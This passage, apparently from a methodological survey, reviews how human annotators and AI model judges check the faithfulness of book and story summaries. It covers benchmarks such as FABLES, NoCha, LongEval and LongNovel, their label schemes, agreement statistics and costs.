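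The strongest case is for hiring people who have read the whole text, since readers outscored skimmers in QuALITY by more than 40 percentage points on texts of only 5,000 tokens. The advice about literary training and subject knowledge rests mostly on common sense. A direct test would have scholars and ordinary readers label the same claims about a novel they had all read. With two people in each group, and paying ordinary readers the FABLES fee of $200 each and scholars $30 an hour, the test would cost about $1,060 per book.

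## Setting the question and checking the labels

Two people who know a novel equally well can label the same summary differently if they understand the task differently. Suppose a summary of *Yellowface* contains 24 correct statements and one invented scene. If readers must give the whole summary a single label, one may call it faithful because nearly all of it is right, while another may call it unfaithful because of the invented scene. Before annotation starts, researchers have to decide how much text each label covers and which labels readers can choose from. Afterward, they have to check how reliable the labels are.

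### Judging a summary whole or in pieces

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, surveyed 162 papers that tested summarisation systems on datasets whose summaries average at least 150 words. In 73% of them, nobody judged the long summaries by hand: 101 papers had no human judgments at all, and in another 17 people judged only short summaries. In the other 44 papers, people judged each long summary as a whole in 37 and judged smaller units such as sentences in only 6. More than one person judged each summary in 33 of the 44, but only 12 papers reported how well the judges agreed.

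The researchers then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories (about 5,200 words) and biomedical articles (about 3,100 words). In one, three people rated each summary as a whole. In the other, the researchers split the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation marks, three people marked each piece as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of faithful pieces. The table shows how far apart the three people's scores were, as an average standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

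| Source texts | Whole summary | Small pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying in the summaries | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Scores from small pieces were closer together in all three cases, though both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order. The comparison slightly favours small pieces because random disagreements partly cancel out in a total. If one person rejects three pieces out of 30 and another rejects three different ones, both give the summary 90% without agreeing on any errors. The whole-summary ratings for the stories also came from an earlier project. The result is good evidence that small pieces give steadier scores, but weaker evidence about whether people agree on what is wrong.

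Small pieces take longer to judge, so Krishna and colleagues checked what would happen if each person judged a random half of them. They compared the order of the summaries, from least to most faithful, with the order from the full set:

Kendall's tau = (pairs of summaries in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, so 89% to 95% of pairs kept their order. The standard deviation between people rose by 30% to 40%. On the biomedical articles, judging 30% or fewer of the pieces gave less consistent scores than rating the whole summary.

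Checking half the claims is enough to compare summaries that contain many errors, but it works badly when errors are rare. In FABLES, Claude 3 Opus's summaries had about 23 claims each, and readers marked 2.1% of the claims unfaithful, or roughly one in every two summaries. Checking half the claims would find about one error in every four summaries. It would also save less than half the money if the project pays people to read the book, because the reading takes just as long.

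Krishna and colleagues also tested whether highlighting the relevant sentences in the source speeds up the work. They took summaries of the science fiction stories and altered 50 pieces, for example by changing a name or adding a "not", and left 50 others alone.

| Help given | Correct | Median time per piece | Median time, first five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
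| Highlights chosen by software | 92% | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Highlights chosen by the researchers | 92% | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Highlights helped only at the start, before people knew the story. Nearly all of the five annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source. Highlights might save more time in a novel, where finding a passage takes longer, but even in these short stories, the best software put the right sentence among its top three suggestions only 61% of the time.

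### Labels that behave like averages

By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people who label whole summaries apply that rule or accept a summary that is mostly right. They used four benchmarks that give each summary a single label but don't label its sentences, so they had five AI models judge each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0).

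The researchers combined these sentence scores in two ways. The strict rule takes the lowest score, so a three-sentence summary with one error gets 0, while averaging the scores gives the same summary 0.67. The researchers then calculated how closely each version correlated with the original labels. The correlations in the table come from the largest of the five models.

| Benchmark | Sentences per summary | Correlation, strict rule | Correlation, average | "Faithful" summaries that all five models questioned | Questioned sentences that a person found unfaithful |
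|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The average matched the labels better for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks.

Model errors could also explain this pattern. A model that wrongly rejects 10% of good sentences will reject at least one sentence in 57% of flawless eight-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9⁸). The strict rule then scores each of these summaries 0 instead of 1, while its average falls only slightly. The average could therefore match the labels better even if people applied the strict rule perfectly. Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate the models had to be to rule this out, and had a person label 492 sentences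 to measure the models' accuracy. All five models were accurate enough. But the calculation assumes that every summary in a benchmark has the same number of sentences and that errors occur independently, and neither is true of real summaries.

The last column of the table gives more direct evidence. A person reviewed up to 25 questioned summaries from each benchmark and confirmed errors in 61 of the 78 sentences that all five models had rejected. People had therefore labelled some summaries faithful even though they contained errors.

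However, HaluEval may be a poor guide to human behaviour. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists its annotator as ChatGPT, not people, in a comparison of benchmarks. Without HaluEval, the clearest case is AggreFact-Other, which has only 644 summaries.

Zhang and colleagues studied short documents, many of them news articles, and nobody has repeated the test on books. But the writers who checked summaries of their own stories behaved similarly, marking errors in summaries they had just rated entirely correct. Readers have more to check in a summary of a novel, and more reason to rely on a general impression.

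Applying the strict rule more carefully wouldn't solve the problem for books, because almost every summary would fail. According to Kim and colleagues, only four of the 130 summaries in FABLES had every claim marked faithful (a footnote gives five). Two of the four were by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which ranked fourth of the five models by its share of faithful claims. Claude 3 Opus ranked first, with 91%, but none of its summaries was entirely faithful. One strict label per summary would therefore have ranked GPT-3.5-Turbo above Claude 3 Opus.

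Labelling each claim separately avoids this averaging if each claim is small enough. Zhang and colleagues found the same averaging when people labelled single sentences that contained several statements. For example, a hurried reader might accept the claim about Patricia Liu confronting June because most of its parts are right.

### Four labels

The results from Kim and colleagues show how often readers in FABLES chose each of the four labels for each model.

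| Model that wrote the summary | Faithful | Unfaithful | Partial support | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 77.6% | 7.6% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71.5% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 11.5% | 17.2% | 2.7% |

Readers chose "partial support" more often than "unfaithful" for every model, so the ranking can depend on whether researchers count partial support as an error. GPT-4 had a clearly lower error rate than GPT-4-Turbo when only unfaithful claims counted (4.6% against 7.6%), but a slightly higher one when partly supported claims counted too (20.5% against 19.7%).

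The label is also hard to apply. The claim about the confrontation is partly right, so "partial support" would have been a defensible answer, but the reader chose "unfaithful". Two people could agree on everything that happens in *Yellowface* and still disagree about that label. The readers said that partly true claims were difficult to judge. When Kim and colleagues later used the labels to test automatic checkers, they left out "partial support" and "can't verify" because these were more subjective, so about 16% of the readers' labels went unused in that test.

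Under NoCha's simpler rule, a claim is false if any part of it is false, so a claim with one wrong detail gets the same label as a claim that is entirely wrong. Researchers who want to know how wrong a claim is can first split it into single statements. The Patricia claim would then need at least four labels, but each would be easier to choose.

### Pairs of claims

The labels "true" and "false" work well in NoCha partly because the writers chose what to claim. Karpinska and colleagues told them that the true claim in each pair had to be indisputably true and the false one indisputably false, although the false claim also had to contain some truth. Writers were not supposed to swap one name for another at random, because that doesn't make a hard claim.

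In one false claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, Sonya befriends Trey's sister Anna, a potter, and "his cousin Owen Poole", who helps to solve the mystery of the lost brides. Owen is Sonya's cousin, not Trey's. If the true version of the claim changes only that detail, a researcher can confirm the error by checking whose cousin Owen is. Details the two claims share, such as Anna's pottery, need checking only once.

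Comparing the two claims can also reveal a bad pair without anyone reading the book. For example, if one claim said that June envies Athena and the other that June resents her, both could be true. Two of the researchers looked for problems like this in all 1,001 pairs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the claim about Owen false for the wrong reason, namely that he isn't actively trying to solve the mystery. A model that rejected the true version on the same grounds would get no credit for the pair.

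The scoring discourages guessing as well. If a model ignores the book and answers "true" with probability *p*, it gets the true claim right with probability *p* and the false one with probability 1 − *p*:

chance of getting a pair right = *p* × (1 − *p*)

Tossing a coin for each claim gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs right, and no other probability of answering "true" does better. A model that always answers "true" gets half the claims right but none of the pairs. The 25% figure depends on showing the model one claim at a time, as Karpinska and colleagues did. If the model were shown both claims and told that exactly one was true, it could get 50% of pairs right by guessing.

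In 2024 tests, a small model called Gemma-10M, given a simplified prompt, labelled 48% of single claims correctly, which looks like guessing. It got only 7.5% of pairs right because it recognised few of the false claims. GPT-4o got 77% of single claims and 56% of pairs right.

Karpinska and colleagues had hoped for more pairs per book but found that good, difficult ones became much harder to write after the first 10 to 15. Pairs also can't replace labelling a model's own statements when the aim is to learn how often its summaries are wrong, because those statements weren't chosen to be easy to settle.

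A project that labels summaries can still borrow part of the method by asking readers to correct each claim they reject. Some readers in FABLES did this without being asked. According to one summary of *The Atonement Murders*, a man was a suspect because the killings were so meticulous, and the reader replied that he was a suspect because he had abused Lilly. Someone else can then check the original claim and the correction as a pair. This works less well when a summary invents a scene, because a correction such as "Patricia never confronts June" doesn't point to any passage.

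### Inference and outside knowledge

Even with clear labels, readers may disagree about what counts as support. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article saying that in 1963 Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket. A summary said he had won the Masters Tournament. Anyone who follows golf knows that the winner gets a green jacket, but the article didn't mention this, so other readers would have no reason to accept the claim.

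To separate such cases, Ding and colleagues defined several kinds of claim and used the definitions to label 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries of short passages. The table applies their labels to claims about novels, mostly taken from FABLES and NoCha.

| Label | Definition | Example | Closest label in FABLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The text states it, in these or equivalent words | Trey, Ace's son, welcomes Sonya to the manor | Faithful |
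| Implicitly supported | It follows from the text, but the text doesn't state it | Clover, a ghost in *Inheritance*, is benevolent | Faithful |
| Out-dependent | It follows only with the help of outside knowledge | *Wildfire* is the second Icebreaker novel | Can't verify |
| Fabricated | Neither the text nor outside knowledge supports it | June admires Athena when they meet | Unfaithful |
| Contradicting | The text rules it out | Owen Poole is Trey's cousin | Unfaithful |
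| Ambiguous | The label depends on how the reader understands the wording | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007" | None |

About 13% of the sentences were implicitly supported and another 9% were out-dependent, so careful people could easily disagree about more than a fifth of them if the instructions didn't cover inference and outside knowledge. Less than 1% were ambiguous. In the factory example, the protests took place in 2007, but the article doesn't date the move to that year, so whether the sentence is right depends on what "in 2007" refers to. It is better to reword a claim like this than to argue over its label.

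The definitions need to change before anyone uses them on books. They would label the false statement that *Wildfire* is the first Icebreaker novel as fabricated, but a reader has to look outside the book to tell it from the true statement in the table. If the task is to judge only what the book supports, both statements should get "can't verify".

Implied facts are harder to check than stated ones. Ding and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if the text logically implies it, which is a high standard for fiction. *Inheritance* never calls the ghost Clover benevolent, but she plays music to cheer Sonya up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. NoCha labels the claim that Clover is benevolent as true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected it because the novel doesn't state it. That answer is defensible on a strict reading of logical implication, since a ghost could be kind for selfish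 reasons.

Missing events raise a similar difficulty. If a novel never shows a confrontation between Patricia and June, a claim that one happened is fabricated rather than contradicting under these definitions, because the confrontation could have taken place between chapters. The distinction doesn't matter if both labels count as unfaithful, but it would matter to someone writing a claim that has to be indisputably false.

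A workable rule for novels is to accept an inference if the reader can point to the passages behind it and a second reader draws the same conclusion. Readers' comments help identify claims that fail this test. One summary of *Divine Rivals* described Forest as torn between protecting Iris and confronting his past. The reader who rejected this claim wrote, "I don't think Forest makes any real effort to confront his past actions", but another reader might think he does.

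### Agreement and consistency in FABLES

For the two FABLES books that had second readers, Kim and colleagues report agreement on 91.3% of 115 claims, or 105 of them, but a kappa of only 0.621. Turning the formula for kappa around shows how much agreement it attributes to chance:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.913 − 0.621) / (1 − 0.621) = 0.77

Chance agreement is so high because most of the claims were faithful. If "partial support" and the other less common labels are combined into "not faithful", the following split fits the published figures closely:

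| | Second reader: faithful | Second reader: not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **First reader: faithful** | 95 | 5 |
| **First reader: not faithful** | 5 | 10 |

In this example, each reader rejects 15 claims, but they both reject only 10 of the same ones. The actual split may be different, but any split with this much chance agreement means that the readers agreed about errors less often than 91.3% suggests, and error labels matter most in a dataset meant to find errors.

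With the overall mix of labels in FABLES, chance agreement would be lower, around 61%, and readers who agreed on 91.3% of claims would have a kappa of about 0.77.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether each reader labelled equivalent claims consistently. Different models often made the same point about a book in different words. One summary of *Wildfire* described Aurora's distress at her father's lack of interest and her parents' failed marriage, while another said she struggled with his lack of attention and affection. For five randomly chosen books, the researchers compared the first summary a reader labelled with the last. Of 127 claims in the first summaries, 46 had an equivalent in the last, and the readers had given matching labels to all 46 pairs.

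This makes it unlikely that they chose labels carelessly. But a point that appears in two models' summaries is probably a major part of the plot, and probably true, so these claims were easier than average. Someone who marked everything as faithful would also have scored 46 out of 46.

### The figures for NoCha

Second readers for NoCha agreed with the original labels more often. In their main text, Karpinska and colleagues report that the second readers' labels matched the originals on 148 of 152 claims from six books, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.960. They report this agreement rate, 97.4%, as human accuracy.

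The appendix gives some different numbers. It lists 128 claims in 76 pairs, although 76 pairs contain 152 claims. It gives human accuracy as 96.9%, which matches 124 correct labels out of 128, so the 128 and the 96.9% may both come from an earlier count. The appendix also reports that readers agreed on 72 of the 76 pairs, then describes "the two pairs" on which they disagreed. If they disagreed on both claims in two pairs, that would explain the four mismatched labels, but they would have agreed on 74 pairs, not 72.

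The alpha is slightly off too. With 152 claims, half of them true, two labels drawn at random differ about 50.2% of the time. Four disagreements would give:

alpha = 1 − (4 / 152) / 0.502 = 0.948

An alpha of 0.960 would fit three disagreements better. The readers still nearly always agreed, but the exact human score is uncertain, which matters for anyone using it as a target for models.

The small samples matter more. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits percentages close to 100.

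| Check | Matching | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABLES, two readers | 105 of 115 claims | 91.3% | 84.7%–95.2% |
| FABLES, same reader twice | 46 of 46 claims | 100% | 92.3%–100% |
| NoCha, single labels | 148 of 152 claims | 97.4% | 93.4%–99.0% |
| NoCha, if two pairs differed | 74 of 76 pairs | 97.4% | 90.9%–99.3% |
| NoCha, if four pairs differed | 72 of 76 pairs | 94.7% | 87.2%–97.9% |

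The rows for pairs are the fairest comparison with the models, because the models had to get both claims in a pair right. Even the lowest figure, 87.2%, is far above GPT-4o's 56%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the claims as independent. The FABLES figure for two readers comes from only two books, and one careless reader could have changed it a lot.

The higher agreement in NoCha may reflect an easier task rather than better readers. Its readers chose between two labels instead of four, and the writers had tried to avoid claims open to dispute. Readers in FABLES had to label whatever the models had written, including claims about themes and style.

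### Errors that agreement doesn't reveal

Readers who agree almost perfectly can still miss the same errors, as the freelancers in STORYSUMM did. Asking one person twice has the same weakness, because a reader who confuses the novel with its sequel will probably do so both times.

Researchers can estimate how many errors readers miss by planting some. Krishna and colleagues did this with short texts, altering 50 pieces to test the highlights. In a project on novels, one reader could write 20 false claims about a book, and the researchers could mix these into the claims another reader checks. At the price per claim in FABLES, labelling the 20 would cost about $33. A reader who misses four of the 20 has probably missed at least as large a share of the real errors, since planted errors tend to be easier to spot than those in a fluent summary.

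### Settling disagreements

Disagreements show which labels to check. No standard procedure exists for books, but the following steps combine methods from these projects with some obvious precautions.

1. Both readers label the claims without seeing each other's answers. They give a reason and a quotation for each claim they don't accept, and note when they are unsure. The researchers calculate agreement from these labels, before any discussion.
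2. For each disagreement, the researchers send each reader the other's reason and quotation and ask both to look at the passage again. This settles most simple factual disputes, such as whether a couple in a NoCha book had been engaged for two years or three.
3. If the readers agree about the story but not about the label, the researchers clarify the instructions or reword the claim, and both readers label it again. Any change to the instructions also applies to similar claims that the readers have already labelled.
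4. If they still disagree about what the book supports, a third person who knows it decides. Where there is no such person, or the claim depends on interpretation, the researchers mark it as disputed and leave it out of the models' scores. They report how many claims they left out.
5. When a dispute reveals a mistake that could affect other labels, the researchers check those too, as Karpinska and colleagues did after the mix-up over *The Great Gatsby*.
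6. Someone rechecks a sample of the labels on which the readers agreed, because some of their shared errors will be among them.

Ding and colleagues required their annotators to pass a quiz on difficult cases before starting. While labeling, the annotators answered simpler questions, such as whether the document supported the sentence, and the software accepted a label only if it was consistent with those answers. A second annotator then reviewed each label. Finally, five AI models judged most of the sentences, and the annotators rechecked any label that differed from a model's judgment.

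Readers can't always settle an argument by quoting the book. Kim and colleagues found that readers had supported every part of their reasoning with evidence only 51.6% of the time, often because the book had no relevant passage to quote. When there is no such passage, readers have to discuss the story itself.

The extra work is affordable once a project has two readers for each book. If readers disagreed about 8.7% of the claims in FABLES, as they did in the sample, there would be about 275 disputes. Having both readers spend another 5.4 minutes on each would take 50 hours and cost about $900, not counting the second readers' original fees.

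Researchers should also keep and publish both sets of original labels, so that others can recalculate the agreement or settle the disputes differently. Krishna and colleagues found in their survey that only 2 of the 44 papers with human judgements of long summaries had released them. They wrote to some of the other teams, and the reasons they received for not sharing the data included compliance rules and lost access to the files.

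## Using models to help or replace the human checker

Published labels let other researchers test model judges, which are AI models that label claims in place of human annotators at lower cost. Model judges need no recruiting and can process any novel that fits into their input, but researchers need labels from people who know the book to measure how often the judges are wrong. Models can also write test claims whose answers are supposedly known in advance, or help a person check claims faster.

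### The first judges of book summaries

Kim and colleagues tested model judges on 723 claims from seven FABLES books, each shorter than 125,000 tokens. The readers had marked 69 of the claims unfaithful and 654 faithful. Each judge received one claim at a time, with either the whole book, five passages found by a keyword search, the readers' quotations, or no evidence.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a judge that accepted every claim would be right 90% of the time. The researchers used F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's rejections that are correct) and recall (the share of the unfaithful claims that it rejects).

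F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that rejected all 723 claims would score 0.17. Kim and colleagues give separate F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The last two columns of the table show how many mistakes of each kind a judge made, calculated from those two scores.

| Judge | Evidence | F1, unfaithful claims | Unfaithful claims caught (of 69) | Faithful claims rejected (of 654) |
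|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | None | 0.167 | 55 | 534 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Readers' quotations | 0.259 | 57 | 315 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Five passages | 0.249 | 41 | 219 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Whole book | 0.386 | 28 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 0.582 | 41 | 31 |

Given five passages, GPT-4-Turbo caught as many errors as Claude 3 Opus did with the whole book. But it also rejected a third of the true claims, presumably because the passages often lacked the evidence for them. It rejected even more true claims when given the readers' quotations, which fits with the quotations being too short for anyone who hasn't read the book. Given the whole book, however, GPT-4-Turbo accepted 41 of the 69 errors.

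Claude 3 Opus was the best judge, but it missed 28 errors, and 31 of its 72 rejections were wrong. Kim and colleagues concluded that it was too unreliable to use. Of its mistakes, 23.1% involved information from outside the narrative, 20.5% required common sense, and 12.8% came from confusing characters. When given the whole book, neither judge caught any of the errors in Claude 3 Opus's summaries. Those summaries had so few errors that this could be chance, but it could also mean that judges do worst on the summaries that most need a careful check.

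### Newer scores

NoCha tests the same skill, since a model that can label its claims could also serve as a judge. GPT-4o did best in the original tests, with 56% of pairs correct. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score at the time, 67.4%.

Keyword search did better on NoCha than on FABLES. On the pairs that all the commercial models could attempt, GPT-4o scored 51.0% with 50 excerpts found by keyword search and 58.2% with the whole book. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40.7% with the whole book, so a stronger model given only excerpts can beat a weaker one given the full text.

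Karpinska and colleagues also found that a model's ability to find one planted sentence in a long text is a poor predictor of its ability to check claims. GPT-4-Turbo had a perfect score on the basic version of that test but got 40.2% of NoCha's pairs right. Two Gemini models refused to give a label in about 48% of cases, probably because of copyright filters. A project should check for refusals before choosing a model as a judge.

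The most recent test on novels is *LongNovel*, from August 2026. Judges received a text and its summary, and rated the summary's consistency from 0 to 5. A rating below 3 counted as a rejection. Like STORYSUMM, *LongNovel* uses balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50.

| Judge | Texts of about 16,000 tokens | Texts of about 100,000 tokens | 95% interval at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
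| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.83 | 0.75–0.90 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.82 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.68 | 0.61–0.75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.755 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.76 |

The intervals are wide because the longest category has only 100 summaries. A majority vote among DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.82, so adding two judges did not improve the score. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score to 0.75 and lowered an older DeepSeek model's.

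On the same measure, Claude 3 Opus would have scored about 0.77 in the 2024 test on FABLES, higher than GPT-5.2-chat. Each FABLES judgment concerned one claim, while a judge in *LongNovel* has to give one verdict on a summary of up to about 1,500 words, so the lower score doesn't mean that judges got worse.

Even a score of 0.83 can be too low when errors are rare. Readers marked 78 of every 1,000 claims in FABLES as unfaithful. A judge that labelled faithful and unfaithful claims alike with 83% accuracy would catch about 65 of those 78 errors but wrongly reject about 157 faithful claims, so about seven in ten of its rejections would be mistaken.

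In *PRELUDE*, the test with invented backstories, 88% of the cases need evidence from several parts of the book, and the best AI systems trailed people by more than 15%. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test of legal citation checking, results depended heavily on how subtle the errors were.

| Model in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | False alarms |
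|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 97.7% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

Legal texts are different from novels, but the same gap probably exists between an invented scene and a slightly wrong motive.

The 2024 finding that models can't do this job is too old to be conclusive. Models did better in later tests, though none did well enough to replace a human reader without further checks. Those tests also left out the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do much better. A project that wants to use a model as a checker should test it on labelled claims instead of relying on published scores.

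### The price of a whole-book check

Claude 3 Opus labelled 937 of NoCha's pairs, or 1,874 claims, for an estimated $3,350, about $1.79 per claim. Kim and colleagues paid their human readers slightly less, $1.65 per claim, and the readers were more accurate.

Nearly all of the cost comes from sending the book to the model:

cost per claim = tokens in the book × price per million tokens ÷ 1,000,000

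Claude 3 Opus cost $15 per million tokens in 2024, while many strong models in 2026 have cost between $2 and $5. The average FABLES book has about 121,500 tokens and 121 claims.

| Price per million tokens | One claim | All the claims about one book |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.24 | $30 |
| $5 | $0.61 | $74 |
| $15 | $1.82 | $221 |
| A human reader in FABLES | $1.65 | $200 |

The model's written reasoning adds to these amounts, but AI companies often give a discount when a customer sends the same text repeatedly, as a judge does when it checks many claims about one novel. Sending all 121 claims in one request would be cheaper still. However, FABLES and NoCha tested judges on one claim at a time, so the judges' scores may not apply to a long list.

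### Claims with a built-in answer

A model can also write the claims or questions from material that is supposed to supply the correct answer, which removes most of the need for readers. Pham and colleagues had models outline novels and then write true and false claims from the outlines. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) started from encyclopedia articles about novels. *LongNovel* combines human summaries with errors that models inserted.

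HAMLET, the benchmark from *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, uses facts that a model extracted from short sections of a book. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) went furthest in *Too Long, Didn't Model* (TLDM) by comparing each model only with itself.

| Dataset | Books | Source of the expected answer | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
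| CLIPPER | 479 out-of-copyright books | Outlines by a model | 66 of 19,000 claims, of which 55 had no faults |
| SagaScale | 103 novels in English or Chinese | Wikipedia or Baidu Baike, plus passages from the novel | 100 of 1,124 questions, of which 95 were fully correct |
| LongNovel | 29 Chinese novels and chapters of English books | Human summaries, inserted errors and verdicts by models | 204 of 600 test summaries |
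| HAMLET | 16 recent novels | Facts that a model extracted from 4,000-token sections | 1,185 of about 22,000 facts, all 814 questions and a sample of the judge's verdicts |
| TLDM | 40 out-of-copyright novels | The model's own answers about single chapters | No labels |

For CLIPPER, Claude outlined each chapter, reducing the average book from about 90,000 tokens to 8,700. It then used the outlines to write pairs of claims, which GPT-4o checked against the same outlines. Each claim cost about $0.05, compared with $1.70 for a human-written claim in NoCha.

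Pham and colleagues also tried giving Claude the whole book and asking for claims directly. Only 26.9% of those claims were free of faults, compared with 83.3% of the claims based on outlines. Much of the difference came from duplicates and wrong chapter references. The share of invalid claims, such as "false" claims that were actually true, was only slightly lower with outlines, at 9.1% compared with 11.5%. The 9.1% is six claims out of 66, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%.

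GPT-4o can't catch errors in the outline because it checks the claim against the outline, not the book. The outlines also leave out small details. After training on CLIPPER's data, a small Llama model got 76.0% of CLIPPER's test pairs right but only 32.2% of NoCha's. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to NoCha's reliance on details that an outline would omit. Someone who used CLIPPER alone to choose a judge could therefore overestimate how well the judge checks such details.

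Du and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 parts of an encyclopedia article and related passages from the novel, and had it write questions with answers. Another model searched the web to confirm each answer. The researchers then dropped questions about obscure matters, judged by the number of Google results, and questions that any of four models could answer without the book. This left 1,124 of the 11,584 questions.

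The web search is a weak safeguard when the encyclopedia is wrong, because it may lead back to the same article or to pages that copied it. The last filter may favour questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers correctly from memory is marked wrong and the question stays in. Five of the 100 sampled questions were not fully correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, missed 20.4% of the questions, so as many as a quarter of its apparent mistakes could be errors in the benchmark.

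SagaScale uses GPT-4o to grade models' short answers by comparing them with the official ones, which requires no knowledge of the novel. On 100 answers, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the researchers' with a kappa of 0.92. High agreement on this task isn't evidence that GPT-4o can check claims against a book.

### Sections read in isolation

HAMLET made judging easier by dividing each novel into sections of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o extracted facts from a section and wrote a question about it. The model being tested received the entire book and answered the question. GPT-4o then checked each sentence of the answer against only the section the question was about.

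Three graduate students with expertise in language technology labeled a sample of 600 sentences. GPT-4o matched their labels on 91.6% of the sentences when given only the section. Another automatic method, which gave GPT-4o the full text, matched on 52.9%, barely better than chance. The majority label from three Mechanical Turk workers, who also saw only the section, matched on 67.8%. Shorter inputs cut the model fees from $10.50 to $0.53, a factor of about 20, though the paper claims savings of up to 25 times.

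This seems to contradict FABLES, where a judge given the whole book did better than one given a few passages. But each HAMLET question comes from a known section, so nobody has to search for the evidence. A sentence from an ordinary summary isn't linked to a section, and most of the work of checking it is finding the right passages.

The shortcut also creates errors. If a HAMLET question was about a 1966 section of *How to Solve Your Own Murder* and a model correctly named the father of Emily's child, a judge that saw only that section would have to call the answer unsupported. This may be one reason HAMLET's scores are so low. Even for GPT-4o, which had the best result, the judge accepted only 61% to 64% of sentences. It accepted an even smaller share of the sentences that matched none of the extracted facts, some of which may have been true statements from elsewhere in the book.

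LongNovel's human summaries share part of this weakness. For the Chinese novels, one annotator summarised each section of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and two others corrected the summary. The English summaries come from an older dataset. The researchers joined the summaries of neighbouring sections and had Gemini 3 Pro shorten the result. If a character lies in one chapter and confesses ten chapters later, a summary of the earlier chapter may present the lie as fact, and the shortened version may keep the error.

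TLDM has no human labels, because Hamilton and colleagues considered reliable labels for whole novels too expensive. A model summarises each chapter separately and then summarises the whole novel, with one sentence per chapter. Software scores how similar the two results are, from 0 to 1. The researchers did the same with characters' last known locations and the amount of time that passes in the story. Testing seven models cost $600 in computing.

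GPT-4.1's summaries scored 0.80 for the shortest novels and 0.82 for those above 128,000 tokens, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 0.75 to 0.30. Summaries of unrelated texts scored about 0.25. A drop like DeepSeek's clearly indicates that a model has trouble with long texts. But a high score shows only that a model is consistent. A model isn't penalized for misunderstanding a chapter the same way both times, and it may lose points if it corrects the mistake after reading the rest of the novel.

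### Errors that models insert

*LongNovel* produced its faulty summaries in two ways. Models rewrote human summaries to add one or more of eight kinds of error, such as a wrong number or a reversed cause. Models also wrote ordinary summaries, which two other models scored for consistency before a third made the final decision.

Inserted errors are cheap and already labeled, but like the errors people plant to test readers, they may be easier to spot than natural ones. The gap between easy and hard errors in the legal citation test shows how much this could matter.

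In *LongNovel*, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.48 at 100,000 tokens before training on the paper's dataset and 0.76 afterwards, slightly above GPT-5.2-chat. It may have become better at checking summaries, or it may have learned to recognise the style of the models that inserted the errors. Testing it on mistakes that readers found in natural summaries would help tell these explanations apart.

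The ordinary summaries avoid that problem but depend on other models' verdicts. If all three models miss a subtle error, the summary containing it is counted as correct. Two annotators checked 204 of the test summaries, with an agreement of 0.902. They saw each faulty summary next to a sound one, which makes differences easier to notice but may draw attention away from errors that both contain.

### Explanations, evidence and debate

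A model can also assist a reader instead of replacing one, most simply by highlighting relevant passages. Highlighting saved little time with the short stories that Krishna and colleagues used, and in a novel it would help only if the model found the right passages.

Recent models often don't find all the evidence needed to confirm an answer. *DocScope* (2026) tested models on long documents other than novels and recorded whether each correct answer came with complete evidence. GPT-5.4 met every evidence requirement for 29.1% of its correct answers, Claude Opus 4.7 for 17.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 14.0%. One requirement was to mark the exact area of the page, which matters little to someone checking a novel. Without that requirement, the figures rise to between 57% and 61%. Even then, a person who looked only at the supplied evidence would often be unable to fully confirm a correct answer.

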